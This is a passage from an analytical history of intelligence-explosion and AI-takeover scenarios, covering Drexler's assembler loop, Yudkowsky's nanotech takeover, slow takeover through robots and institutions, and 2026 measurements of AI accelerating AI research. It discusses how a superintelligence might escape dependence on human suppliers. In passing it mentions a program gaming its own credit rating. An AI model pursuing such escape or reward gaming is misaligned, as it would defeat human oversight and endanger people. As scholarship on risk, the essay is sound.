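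In 2000 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked this line of argument in an essay called "One-Half of a Manifesto". He wrote that hardware had improved exponentially but software had not. Programs grew slower and more bloated as computers became faster, and large programs were brittle, breaking where a natural system would bend. Superhuman machines would need enormous programs, he argued, and nobody knew how to make even ordinary ones reliable.

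Larger programs are harder to check because any two parts might interfere with each other. A program with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so ten parts make 45 pairs and a thousand make nearly 500,000. Faster hardware runs the program in less time but doesn't reduce the number of pairs that someone has to check.

Vinge (2005) took this possibility seriously in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, which sketches a future without a singularity, where hardware and software level off and programmers must choose between "software archeology" and reinventing the wheel. Kurzweil had disagreed with Lanier in a 2001 reply, pointing to speech recognition programs, whose price had fallen from $5,000 to $50 in fifteen years while their vocabulary grew a hundredfold. The chess programs described earlier are further evidence against Lanier's general claim, since better software made them thousands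 of times more efficient.

A more fundamental reply is that nobody has to write the program by hand. Today's language models are produced by training, and a small error in one of their billions of numbers usually changes almost nothing, unlike an error in a line of code. Lanier described the software of his time accurately, but he underestimated this alternative. Brittleness is still a problem, however. AI models increasingly write conventional code, and they do worst at the kind that worried Lanier. OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of their assignments to write code for the systems that run its models. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) contrasts this weakness with the agents' skill at monitoring training runs.

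### Does AI speed up AI research?

Good's argument became measurable in 2026, and the results for Anthropic and OpenAI differ.

| Developer | Comparison | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own models before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Anthropic | The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI | Its progress since August 2025 against the general trend since late 2024 | about 1.2 times |

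The Anthropic figures come from METR, an independent evaluator that spent eleven weeks on the question, had access to results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, a number METR considers very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

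The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers, on which progress may be faster than in messier work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the reasoning.

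OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the work of the company's agents more directly, covering the period to October. That month, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of this increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. According to the summary in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the report's index of overall progress rose by 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 in the research group Epoch AI's estimate of the general trend.

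These results conflict less than they seem to. The companies used different indices, periods and baselines, and when METR included other developers' models, its figure moved much closer to OpenAI's. A real difference between the companies may remain. Unreleased models account for part of the acceleration that METR found. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

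All the measured gains are far smaller than the staff's own impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey. But even an accurate twelvefold gain need not speed up the whole company much. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

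1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If AI made a little over half the work (*f* = 0.55) 12 times faster (*s* = 12), research as a whole would go twice as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. An explosion would require AI to take over the remaining work too.

That remaining work includes choosing what to try. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one credited the assistant with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. In a September post also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it aimed to have an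 automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, too, AI served mostly as an assistant and could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The evidence therefore supports a weak form of Moravec's third step, because machines now help design their successors, which speeds up the work. It does not yet establish Good's intelligence explosion. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year. If each further two years' worth of progress took half as long as the last, the next would take six months and the one after that three months, but one speedup is not enough to tell whether the pattern will continue. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

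### Computer premises and economic premises

Only some of the steps depend on the idealised computer of the earlier sections.

| Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Some program can do any human job | A universal machine with enough speed and memory |
| A program can replace a particular mind | The same, plus a complete and accurate reading of a brain |
| Each generation designs the next one faster | Part computation, part experiments and chip factories |
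| Machines cost less than people | Prices of chips, energy and robots |
| Societies that refuse fall behind and lose | Trade, war and the chance of an agreement |
| Robot factories multiply without people | Engineering: a factory that can make all its own parts |
| Machines gain control | Ownership, law and politics |

Cost connects the two kinds of premise. A program that is possible on Turing's endless tape may need a very large machine in practice. The fourth premise can therefore be false for years even if the first is true, because a machine that does an engineer's work for ten million dollars a year would replace very few engineers. Falling prices can remove that obstacle, but they don't by themselves determine who owns the machines or whether competitors agree to slow down.

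## How artificial intelligence and nanotechnology were joined

Takeover through competition is slow, because machines depend on human factory workers until robots can replace them. A machine that could quickly build anything from common materials would remove that delay. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that AI would design such machines, and that the machines would then make AI enormously faster. Moravec knew the argument early because he reviewed the book for *Technology Review* in October 1986 (Moravec 1986).

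### The loop in *Engines of Creation*

Chapters 3 and 5 describe a loop with four stages:

1. Engineers design and simulate molecular machines on computers before anyone can build them, which Drexler called design-ahead.
2. Software takes over more of the design work and brings the first assembler sooner.
3. Assemblers build the designs that have piled up, including far better computers.
4. AI runs on those computers and designs the next generation of machines.

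Because the designs would come before the hardware, Drexler expected years of quiet work to produce hardware very suddenly. Technology would then advance rapidly until it reached the limits set by natural law, and stop there. Good had specified no such limit for his intelligence explosion.

The loop needs only technical AI, one of two kinds that Drexler distinguished. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads to automated engineering and science. Social AI deals with human minds and leads to machines that pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Drexler thought technical AI would matter more and might be easier, because an engineering program does not have to imitate a person. But the two arrived together in language models, which learned conversation and engineering from the same text, so a system that can design machinery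 can probably also persuade people to build it.

Drexler's best example of automated engineering was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that varied its own rules of thumb and kept the ones that worked. Lenat gave it the 200 pages of rules for a naval war game and a program to simulate battles. It designed fleets overnight, and Lenat culled them in the morning. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. Their odd-looking fleets won the national championship in 1981 and, under changed rules, in 1982. The organisers then said they would cancel the contest if he won again. Drexler expected engineers to work like this in future, setting goals and choosing among the machine's proposals.

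To estimate how fast such a machine could think, he compared brains with electronics. A synapse responds in about a thousandth of a second, and experimental switches of the time were a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals are about a million times faster. He used the smaller ratio. At a million times human speed, ten seconds of running time equal

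10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 2,800 hours

of thought, which is a year's work at eight hours a day. In an hour the machine would do the work of 360 engineer-years. Drexler pictured it as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug. It would use 15 megawatts, and three tonnes of water per minute would carry off the heat. The cooling works out, since that much power warms that much water by about 70 degrees.

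The estimate covers only hardware. It assumes a device with as many parts working at once as a brain has synapses, and in Drexler's account, building one would require assemblers. The millionfold speed would therefore result from the loop and could not help start it. Today's language models run on ordinary chips and write perhaps tens of times faster than a person speaks.

Drexler was much less sure of AI than of assemblers. He wrote that genuine AI would require new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". Alternatively, he suggested, molecular machines could map a brain cell by cell, so that engineers could copy its structure without understanding it. On this view, either technology could come first and help produce the other.

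### States and safeguards

Chapter 11 treats replicators and advanced AI as threats in themselves, then discusses what Drexler called a more traditional danger, governments that use them. He did not say which was worse, but he wrote that protecting assemblers from theft and abuse was "a different and greater problem" than making them harmless, because it meant facing intelligent opponents.

Drexler argued that rulers have always needed people to work and fight for them, which gave even harsh governments a reason to keep their subjects alive. With assemblers and AI, a state could watch everyone cheaply and also do without its people, since robots would replace the workers and AI would replace the engineers, administrators and perhaps the leaders. Drexler thought a democracy might handle this well, but that a totalitarian state might kill people it no longer needed. He concluded that no oppressive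 state could be allowed to develop these technologies first.

He proposed several safeguards:

- limited assemblers, which make only the products in their program and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all
- sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, in which anyone can experiment but which destroy their contents if someone tries to open them
- destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made, to slow down imitators
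- active shields, automated defences that hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs
- AI systems of different designs that check one another

The last proposal relies on redundancy, which Drexler illustrated with a bridge that needs five cables to stay up. Each cable breaks about once a year and takes a day to repair. With six cables the bridge lasts about ten years, and with ten it lasts more than ten million years, but only if the cables fail independently. A thousand copies of one AI model share the same faults, so they tend to fail together. Drexler recognised this and asked for separate designs, which are hard to get when the leading developers train similar networks on much of the same text.

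Active shields have a different weakness, since Drexler admitted that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system to stop it. This would leave a period of danger before the shields were ready. To get through it, he relied on a leading group of democracies using AI that worked a million times faster than human engineers, which would give them a million years' worth of engineering in one year. His defence therefore rests on the same assumption as the threat, that engineering consists mostly of thinking. If experiments set the pace, the shields will be delayed too.

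In chapter 12 he rejected bans because ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to both technologies in small steps, with no obvious place to draw a line, and because inspectors could not find microscopic machines or hidden software. He also rejected a balance of power, since a lag of a single day could be fatal. His remaining option was for the democracies to take the lead, with institutions open enough to reassure the Soviet Union and perhaps include it. But a rival who believed that a one-day lag could be fatal would probably not have been reassured.

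### From Drexler to Yudkowsky

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on a mailing list. The announcement, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *Nanotechnology*, a post from the same month that promotes the essay, estimates when the singularity will arrive. It assumes that the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, that computers of the day perform 10^12, and that their speed doubles every eighteen months, so computers would match the brain in about 25 years. Computers would then do the research themselves, so each doubling would take half as long as the last, and all the remaining doublings would take three more years in total. This puts the singularity in about 2025. The post acknowledges that this quick version is implausible, and compares it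 to expecting a dish of bacteria to outweigh its surroundings. It also predicts that machines will surpass human minds before nanotechnology becomes familiar.

About four years later, Yudkowsky explained the hurry in *The Plan to Singularity*. He called AI the best way to reach greater-than-human intelligence and nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so he thought AI had to come first to rescue humanity. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and within a few years had decided that a superintelligence would itself be deadly unless its makers got its goals right. His later writing treats nanotechnology as a tool of AI rather than a rival danger.

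Others at the institute made the same connection more optimistically. GOOD's *Building the Everything Machine* answers the objection that a superintelligence would still depend on the slow people around it by saying that it might leapfrog human industry altogether. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, suggested that greater-than-human intelligence might be the most direct route to nanofactories.

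In Yudkowsky's own version, the superintelligence starts with molecules that people can already make and uses them to build successively better tools, until it has machinery of the kind Drexler described. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical essay that draws on advice from Philip Moriarty, explains that Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again argue that such a machine would build its own infrastructure. The organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), maintains a companion website to the book.

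In this argument, molecular machinery quickly frees the AI from human suppliers, and does so in a space too small for anyone to notice. Speed matters because, to a mind 10,000 times as fast as ours, waiting an hour for a technician would feel like more than a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist on the details. They compare humanity to a chess player who faces a much stronger program and can predict the loss without predicting the moves. The analogy is fair for goals and tactics, but an engineer who works with new molecules, unlike a chess player, does not know every rule and cannot see every piece.

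### How much of design is computation?

EURISKO won because its simulator was nearly perfect. The rules of the game decided what happened in a battle, and Lenat had typed them in. Drexler believed molecules could be simulated almost as accurately. He pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci designed gears and bearings that worked centuries later because he understood geometry and leverage, while his flying machines failed because nobody yet understood aerodynamics. Drexler thought molecular machines were like the gears because the laws that govern molecules are well known.

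But knowing the laws does not always make the answer computable. On an ordinary computer, the work of calculating exactly how electrons behave grows exponentially with their number, so chemists use approximations. The speed of a reaction depends on the height of an energy barrier, and an error Δ*E* in that height changes the predicted speed by a factor of

e^(Δ*E*/*kT*)

where *kT* is the thermal energy of the earlier sections. At room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts, which is common for the faster methods, makes the prediction wrong by a factor of about fifty. Following the motion of every atom is slow as well. A simulation usually advances in steps of about two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so a single assembler operation lasting a microsecond takes 500 million steps.

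A designer can work around some of this. Drexler recommended wide safety margins and alternative designs in case one fails. This is sensible for stiff gears and bearings but helps less with reactions, where a small error can determine which product forms. More search can make matters worse, because a program that tries billions of designs will find some that look good only because the simulator is wrong. EURISKO had a mild version of this problem when one of its rules earned the highest possible rating by assigning itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Drexler inadvertently conceded the limits of simulation in his description of a sealed laboratory, where the simulation is always right because the computer "cheats" by moving real molecules and checking what happened.

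Proteins provide the best evidence so far of how quickly AI could solve design problems. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. An older version of Yudkowsky's scenario, quoted in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, had left that problem to a superintelligence. A much less capable system was enough, which supports people who expect AI to make design fast. But the scenario's later steps did not follow. Foresight Institute's *Designing Molecular Machines Workshop* (2022) still listed better design and simulation tools among the things that could speed up many areas of the field.

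Designing new proteins also became much easier. In results published in 2023, 19 percent of the proteins that the program RFdiffusion designed to stick to a chosen target did so in the laboratory, about a hundred times the earlier rate. Another program, BindCraft, averaged 46 percent in results published in 2025. At that rate, testing eight designs gives a 99 percent chance that at least one works. But if a machine has a hundred new parts, and each works with probability 0.46 independently of the others, the chance that all of them work the first time is about 2 in 10^34. The designer therefore has to test parts along the way, and each test takes time.

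If a project needs *n* rounds of design and testing, with *d* days of thought and *e* days of experiment in each, a mind *s* times faster than a person finishes in

*n* × (*d*/*s* + *e*)

days. Suppose there are 100 rounds, each with a month of thought and a week in the laboratory. People need ten years. A machine a million times faster still needs almost two, because the weeks in the laboratory remain. To do much better it has to need fewer rounds, which a superhuman designer might well manage, or shorten the experiments.

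Drexler answered that AI would run a million experiments at once on equipment that assemblers had built in minutes. That may be right once assemblers exist. Until then, AI has to use ordinary laboratories, where experiments must wait for living cells and chemical reactions. The first cycle of his loop could therefore take years, even if later cycles were fast.

Robots have started to shorten the experiments. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, about one every ten hours. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none was new, partly because the software had misread X-ray measurements. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, had tested about 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. These gains are useful, but they are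 improvements to well-understood procedures and still far from new machinery.

### Takeover without nanotechnology

If assemblers turn out to be impossible, or take fifty years to develop, an AI would need ordinary robots, mines, power stations and chip plants to operate without people. Drexler had also described this kind of automation. In chapter 4 he mentions a Fujitsu Fanuc factory whose machining section ran day and night, with nineteen workers during the day and none at night. The factory made 250 machines a month, including 100 robots. He imagined automation spreading until the whole industrial network became a "gigantic, clanking replicator" that could copy itself.

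Such a replicator would grow far more slowly than gray goo. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, most of them stationary arms. If their number doubled every year, it would pass a billion in about eight years. At the actual growth rate of roughly 9 percent a year, that would take about sixty years. Throughout that time the AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would soon stop running if it turned against them before it could replace them.

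The sudden takeover, in which people lose within days and without warning, therefore relies heavily on nanotechnology or something equally fast, while the slow one does not. In a slow takeover, people would have years to notice it, but they would also grow dependent on the machines in that time. Weaker AI systems might be running most of the economy before any AI could design an assembler, and then it would hardly matter whether assemblers were possible.

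An AI could also gain control through institutions that already own factories and command police. Drexler's argument about labour applies equally to ordinary robots, since it requires only that rulers can manage without their subjects. If a few people still give the orders, the result is tyranny, not a machine takeover. But Drexler also observed that nobody really controls a state, not even its rulers, and this matters more when AI supplies most of the advice and carries out most of the decisions.

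### Drexler's later view of AI

In his 2006 letter to readers, Drexler wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence still required new ideas. His work then turned towards AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, and by 2019 he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written there, Drexler (2019) criticised the usual picture of a superintelligence as a single agent that pursues goals and rewrites itself.

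He proposed thinking of AI as a set of services. One system translates, another designs circuits, another checks the design, and some develop new services. In a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he called research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate". Automating those tasks speeds up AI development without any system modifying itself. Bounded systems can also do the separate jobs that make up an engineering project, while people choose among the results. On this account, the design loop described in 1986 can still run without a single mind in charge of it.

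The change was smaller than it looks, because Chapter 11 had already described a proposal called Agora, in which many simple programs sell one another services and together produce good designs. Drexler dropped the image of a fast artificial brain at the centre and stopped estimating speed from synapses. Instead, he compared machines with brains on particular tasks, such as vision and translation, as Moravec did with the retina. He concluded that 10^15 operations per second probably exceeds what a brain can do.

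*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. Language models soon gave this scepticism some support, because Drexler had expected specialised systems for specialised services, but one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written four years after Drexler's report, he accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that someone would probably build them, though he still saw no good argument for preferring them. He noted that a language model has no goals of its own but can imitate an AI that does, and that a model able to imitate many characters could imitate the worst of them.

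The companies' research in 2026 fits his description fairly well, because agents speed it up by completing separate tasks while people choose the direction. But the same general models do nearly all of those tasks, which fits his description less well. A services economy also offers little protection against displacement, because customers can hand over one job after another until no important ones are left.

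Drexler ended his 2023 update by predicting that the main threat would be misaligned humans, through "irresponsibility, power-seeking, or malice". In a chapter he wrote in 1986, he had worried most about accidents with replicators and about governments.

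## How the scenarios were received

Drexler's first strong supporters worked with computers. Minsky, who wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, also supervised Drexler's doctoral work at MIT. The historian McCray (2012) describes several others in *California Dreamin'*. Nils Nilsson, a professor of computer science at Stanford, sponsored a course that Drexler taught there in 1988. John Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, backed Drexler because he reasoned that nobody could design atomically precise machines without such software, and he hoped to sell it. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of 1992, although it is about chemistry and mechanical engineering.

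People close to the field explained this enthusiasm in different ways. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, said programmers loved the idea that they "could do with atoms what you can do with bits". Garfinkel thought that people trained in recursion and parallel computing were drawn to the idea of a machine that copies itself and then works alongside its copies. Drexler answered that computer scientists are really engineers, who think about what people can build tomorrow, while chemists and physicists think about what they can study today. These explanations may all be true, but programmers' support is weak evidence that assemblers would work, because programmers were experts in controlling an assembler's arm and the dispute was about the chemistry at its tip.

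### Chemists and the question of credit

Many chemists dismissed the idea, but their views were more mixed than the headline on Garfinkel's critique, "Chemistry says it can't happen", suggests. Danheiser disliked Drexler's comparison of chemistry to shaking nuts and bolts in a bag until they form a machine. He said chemists shape the pieces so that they assemble themselves. But he also thought the enthusiasts were doing "a great service" by making chemistry glamorous to high school students, and he was reluctant to discourage them. Nowick complained that Drexler was posing as a visionary "without actually doing anything", and wished that chemists had someone to promote their own work as loudly. These complaints concern credit and professional standards, so they would apply even if every structure Drexler drew were stable.

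Relations improved for a while in the 1990s. Smalley gave the keynote at Foresight's fifth conference in November 1997, which 325 people attended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. A year later the keynote speaker was Steven Chu, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on manipulating atoms. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes the 1998 conference as a triumph for Drexler but raises the possibility that the scientists then joining the field would leave him behind.

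Smalley had credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. Engineering & Science (2005), the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, wrongly adds that this interest eventually led to his Nobel Prize. The prize was for the discovery of fullerenes, which he and his colleagues made in 1985, the year before the book came out.

By 2001 Smalley was attacking assemblers in print on chemical grounds. He also worried that public fear would threaten support for research, and in 2003 he told Drexler that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". A chemist can honestly hold both views, and his chemical arguments have to be judged on their merits. But he probably would not have argued so publicly if the only issue had been how many reactions an assembler's arm can perform.

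### Artificial life and the press

Few journalists came to the first artificial life workshop in 1987. The second, in 1990, drew more than twice as many scientists, and Yaeger, who worked at Apple and attended both, noticed quite a few reporters there. Many speakers at the second workshop went straight to new results instead of explaining the basics of their subjects to one another, as speakers had at the first. Yaeger thought this might be a sign that a real research community was forming.

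The results were mostly modest. Gerald Joyce of the Scripps Clinic had evolved an RNA molecule that cuts DNA. Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos had let computer instructions mutate and compete, but a random mixture of them had never produced self-sustaining organisms.

The Los Angeles Times column *Artificial Life in the Process of Evolution*, which quoted Moravec's "This is the end", separated this research from the prophecies. It said that growing software instead of writing it seemed a good idea, as did evolving new drugs. But it said that anyone who believed software would replace people was playing with something "strictly loony tunes", and that what they hoped to create would be as threatening as the atomic bomb. These two criticisms are inconsistent, because the project could not be a threat if it could not succeed.

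Farmer had said that shunning artificial life without deeper thought showed "a shallow anthropocentrism". The columnist cheerfully accepted the label but gave no reason why artificial life would fail. Not wanting a successor species is a reasonable objection to the goal of creating one, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

*Scientific American* was just as hostile to nanotechnology. In *Waiting for Breakthroughs*, Stix (1996) presented Drexler's followers as prophets of global abundance whom nanoscale researchers had challenged. According to a reader's letter of complaint, which the Foresight Institute put on its website, Stix had compared people at a Foresight conference to acolytes, Drexler to the cartoon character Mr. Peabody, and the field to "cargo cult science", Feynman's name for work that imitates the outward forms of science without its substance.

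Foresight published a rebuttal on the web, and *Scientific American* replied that the proper way to comment was a letter to the editor. According to *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, the Foresight Institute's own account of the quarrel, the editor-in-chief offered no technical arguments but claimed he could get some if he tried. Foresight was not neutral, and it admitted to having fun with its answer. Stix did report scientists' doubts, but the comparisons that offended the reader were about manners and standing.

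Moravec's forecast got a more serious hearing on 6 March 1999, when more than 300 people came to a symposium at Indiana University called "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?" He, Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld of MIT had all just published books about thinking machines. The organiser, Rob Kling, thought the three writers avoided economics. *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he asked whether superintelligent machines grow, spring up or are "built by companies". He argued that industry wanted machines for narrow tasks and that there was little demand for general intelligence.

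Like Penrose's review nine years earlier, this objection challenged Moravec's argument itself, which relied on employers buying the machines. It was sensible in 1999, but companies later built general systems because one language model can do many narrow jobs. Benjamin Kuipers, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, raised a question of values instead. He wanted scientists to investigate what the mind is, but pointed out that knowing how to split atoms does not mean we should build a global nuclear arsenal.

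### Bill Joy's case for giving up knowledge

These scenarios reached a much larger public in April 2000 through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he listened to Kurzweil and Searle argue in a hotel bar about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quotes a long passage about people who come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Readers learn on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

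He then found a similar argument in Moravec's *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space.

Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and Joy changed his mind. This was a poor reason to do so, because a molecule that switches a current is very different from an arm that builds things.

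His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and nanobots can all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and protected information. The new technologies may require only knowledge, so individuals and small groups could use them.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, so governments cannot easily confine the work to national laboratories.
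4. Shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Machines that hunt gray goo might attack the biosphere, like an immune system that attacks its own body.
5. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and our problems might follow us.
6. People should therefore limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he called relinquishment.

Joy's first step combines three things at very different stages. A virus already copies itself by using its host's cells. A robot would need a factory that can make all its own parts, and an assembler would need chemistry that nobody has demonstrated. Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but he was wrong. But his second step does not depend on assemblers, and it applies well to biology.

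His model for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, followed by international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that commercial technologies would be harder to police, since inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. He proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale and new protection for companies' secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to be willing to report violations even if they suffered for it.

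The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. The governments that signed it were also agreeing to give up only weapons, while Joy wanted companies to give up research that might make them rich and cure diseases.

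### The replies to Joy

The essay attracted a great deal of attention. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also raised his concerns at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. However, Chaudhry (2000) reported in *Valley to Bill Joy* that Joy's own industry in Silicon Valley was not impressed. *Joy to the World*, a hostile magazine piece, includes personal details unrelated to replicators, such as Joy's all-black outfits, narrow glasses and home in Aspen, and describes him as "earnest and elitist as a Harvard professor".

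John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid gave Joy a more useful answer. They recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. They argued that Joy looked at technology in isolation and ignored the governments, companies and protesters that redirect it as it develops. The household reactor is a good example of this, but the bomb is a weaker one, because governments did build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck.

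Kurzweil was willing to relinquish replicators that can survive in the wild, but not nanotechnology as a whole. His position is close to the moratorium that Freitas proposed the same month as Joy's essay, and to the 2024 recommendation against mirror bacteria. A narrow ban has a better chance of succeeding than Joy's broad one, especially if it comes before anyone has built or made money from what it bans.

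### Gray goo in Britain

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought the scenarios to readers who had never heard of Drexler. It opens with Farmer and Belin's forecast of a new class of organisms. In the story, swarms of tiny flying robots evolve and infect people. University of Toronto Magazine said that the plot was based on Drexler's gray goo and that he had since dismissed the scenario as myth. Drexler had retreated less than that, since he still thought such replicators were physically possible.

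In 2003 the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, began asking questions about nanotechnology, and British newspapers ran banner headlines about gray goo. According to the Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?*, so few people knew about the subject that the main source appeared to be Drexler's 1986 book. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had also just written that no known physical law ruled out machines eating the whole biosphere. The prince later said he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that such beliefs belonged in science fiction.

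The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, wrote that he had already declared it free of social problems and wanted the scientists to confirm this. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some experts there were more worried that nanotubes and other tiny particles might harm people's health in unexpected ways.

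The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), has the same priorities. It calls for immediate research on the effects of nanoparticles, rules to limit exposure to them, and public debate. A survey for the study found that only 29 percent of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology, so the headlines had alarmed relatively few people. Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution* reports that one panel member called gray goo "science fiction" and that the panel was just as doubtful that nanotechnology would eliminate cancer.

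Corporate Watch nevertheless thought the report vindicated the groups that had been expressing concern. The report did support their worries about particles, which were already in products, but the panel said little about replicators. The workshop's verdict was a statement of opinion, and the more thorough American review of 2006 did not repeat it.

The press kept covering the subject. When the prince compared the possible risks to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, a member of the study's working group complained in Physics World of an "extraordinary media fuss".

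### American money without assemblers

President Bill Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative at Caltech in January 2000. Its planners adopted the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler had made popular, but largely ignored his contributions, according to McCray. In an article on nanotechnology policy, McCray puts federal funding at almost a billion dollars in 2004. The money paid for new materials, electronics and instruments, but not for a programme to build an assembler.

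Congress made the same choice in a law of December 2003, treating replicators as a possible hazard but not as something to build. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together without an arm to guide them. Another clause requested advice on whether standards or guidelines were needed for self-replicating machines and for the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

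Doubts about the chemistry were part of the reason. Publicity probably mattered too, since officials who wanted a billion dollars a year did not want to explain gray goo to voters. They were not opposed to bold predictions in general. Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, helped organise a 2001 conference on enhancing human performance. According to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), many participants in it and its successors openly accepted ideas such as copying minds into machines. A 2007 report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed Kurzweil's singularity.

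Geraci, a scholar of religion, also writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. Kurzweil testified in favour of the 2003 law, but the White House had proposed an increase of more than 80 percent three years earlier, so he can hardly have caused most of the growth.

Engineers took the predictions about minds seriously enough to argue with them. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine read by more than 385,000 people in engineering, published a special report on the singularity. Most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but nearly all thought this was centuries away at the earliest. That estimate already looks far too long because AI systems are proving major theorems only eighteen years later.

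### Why the scenarios found an audience

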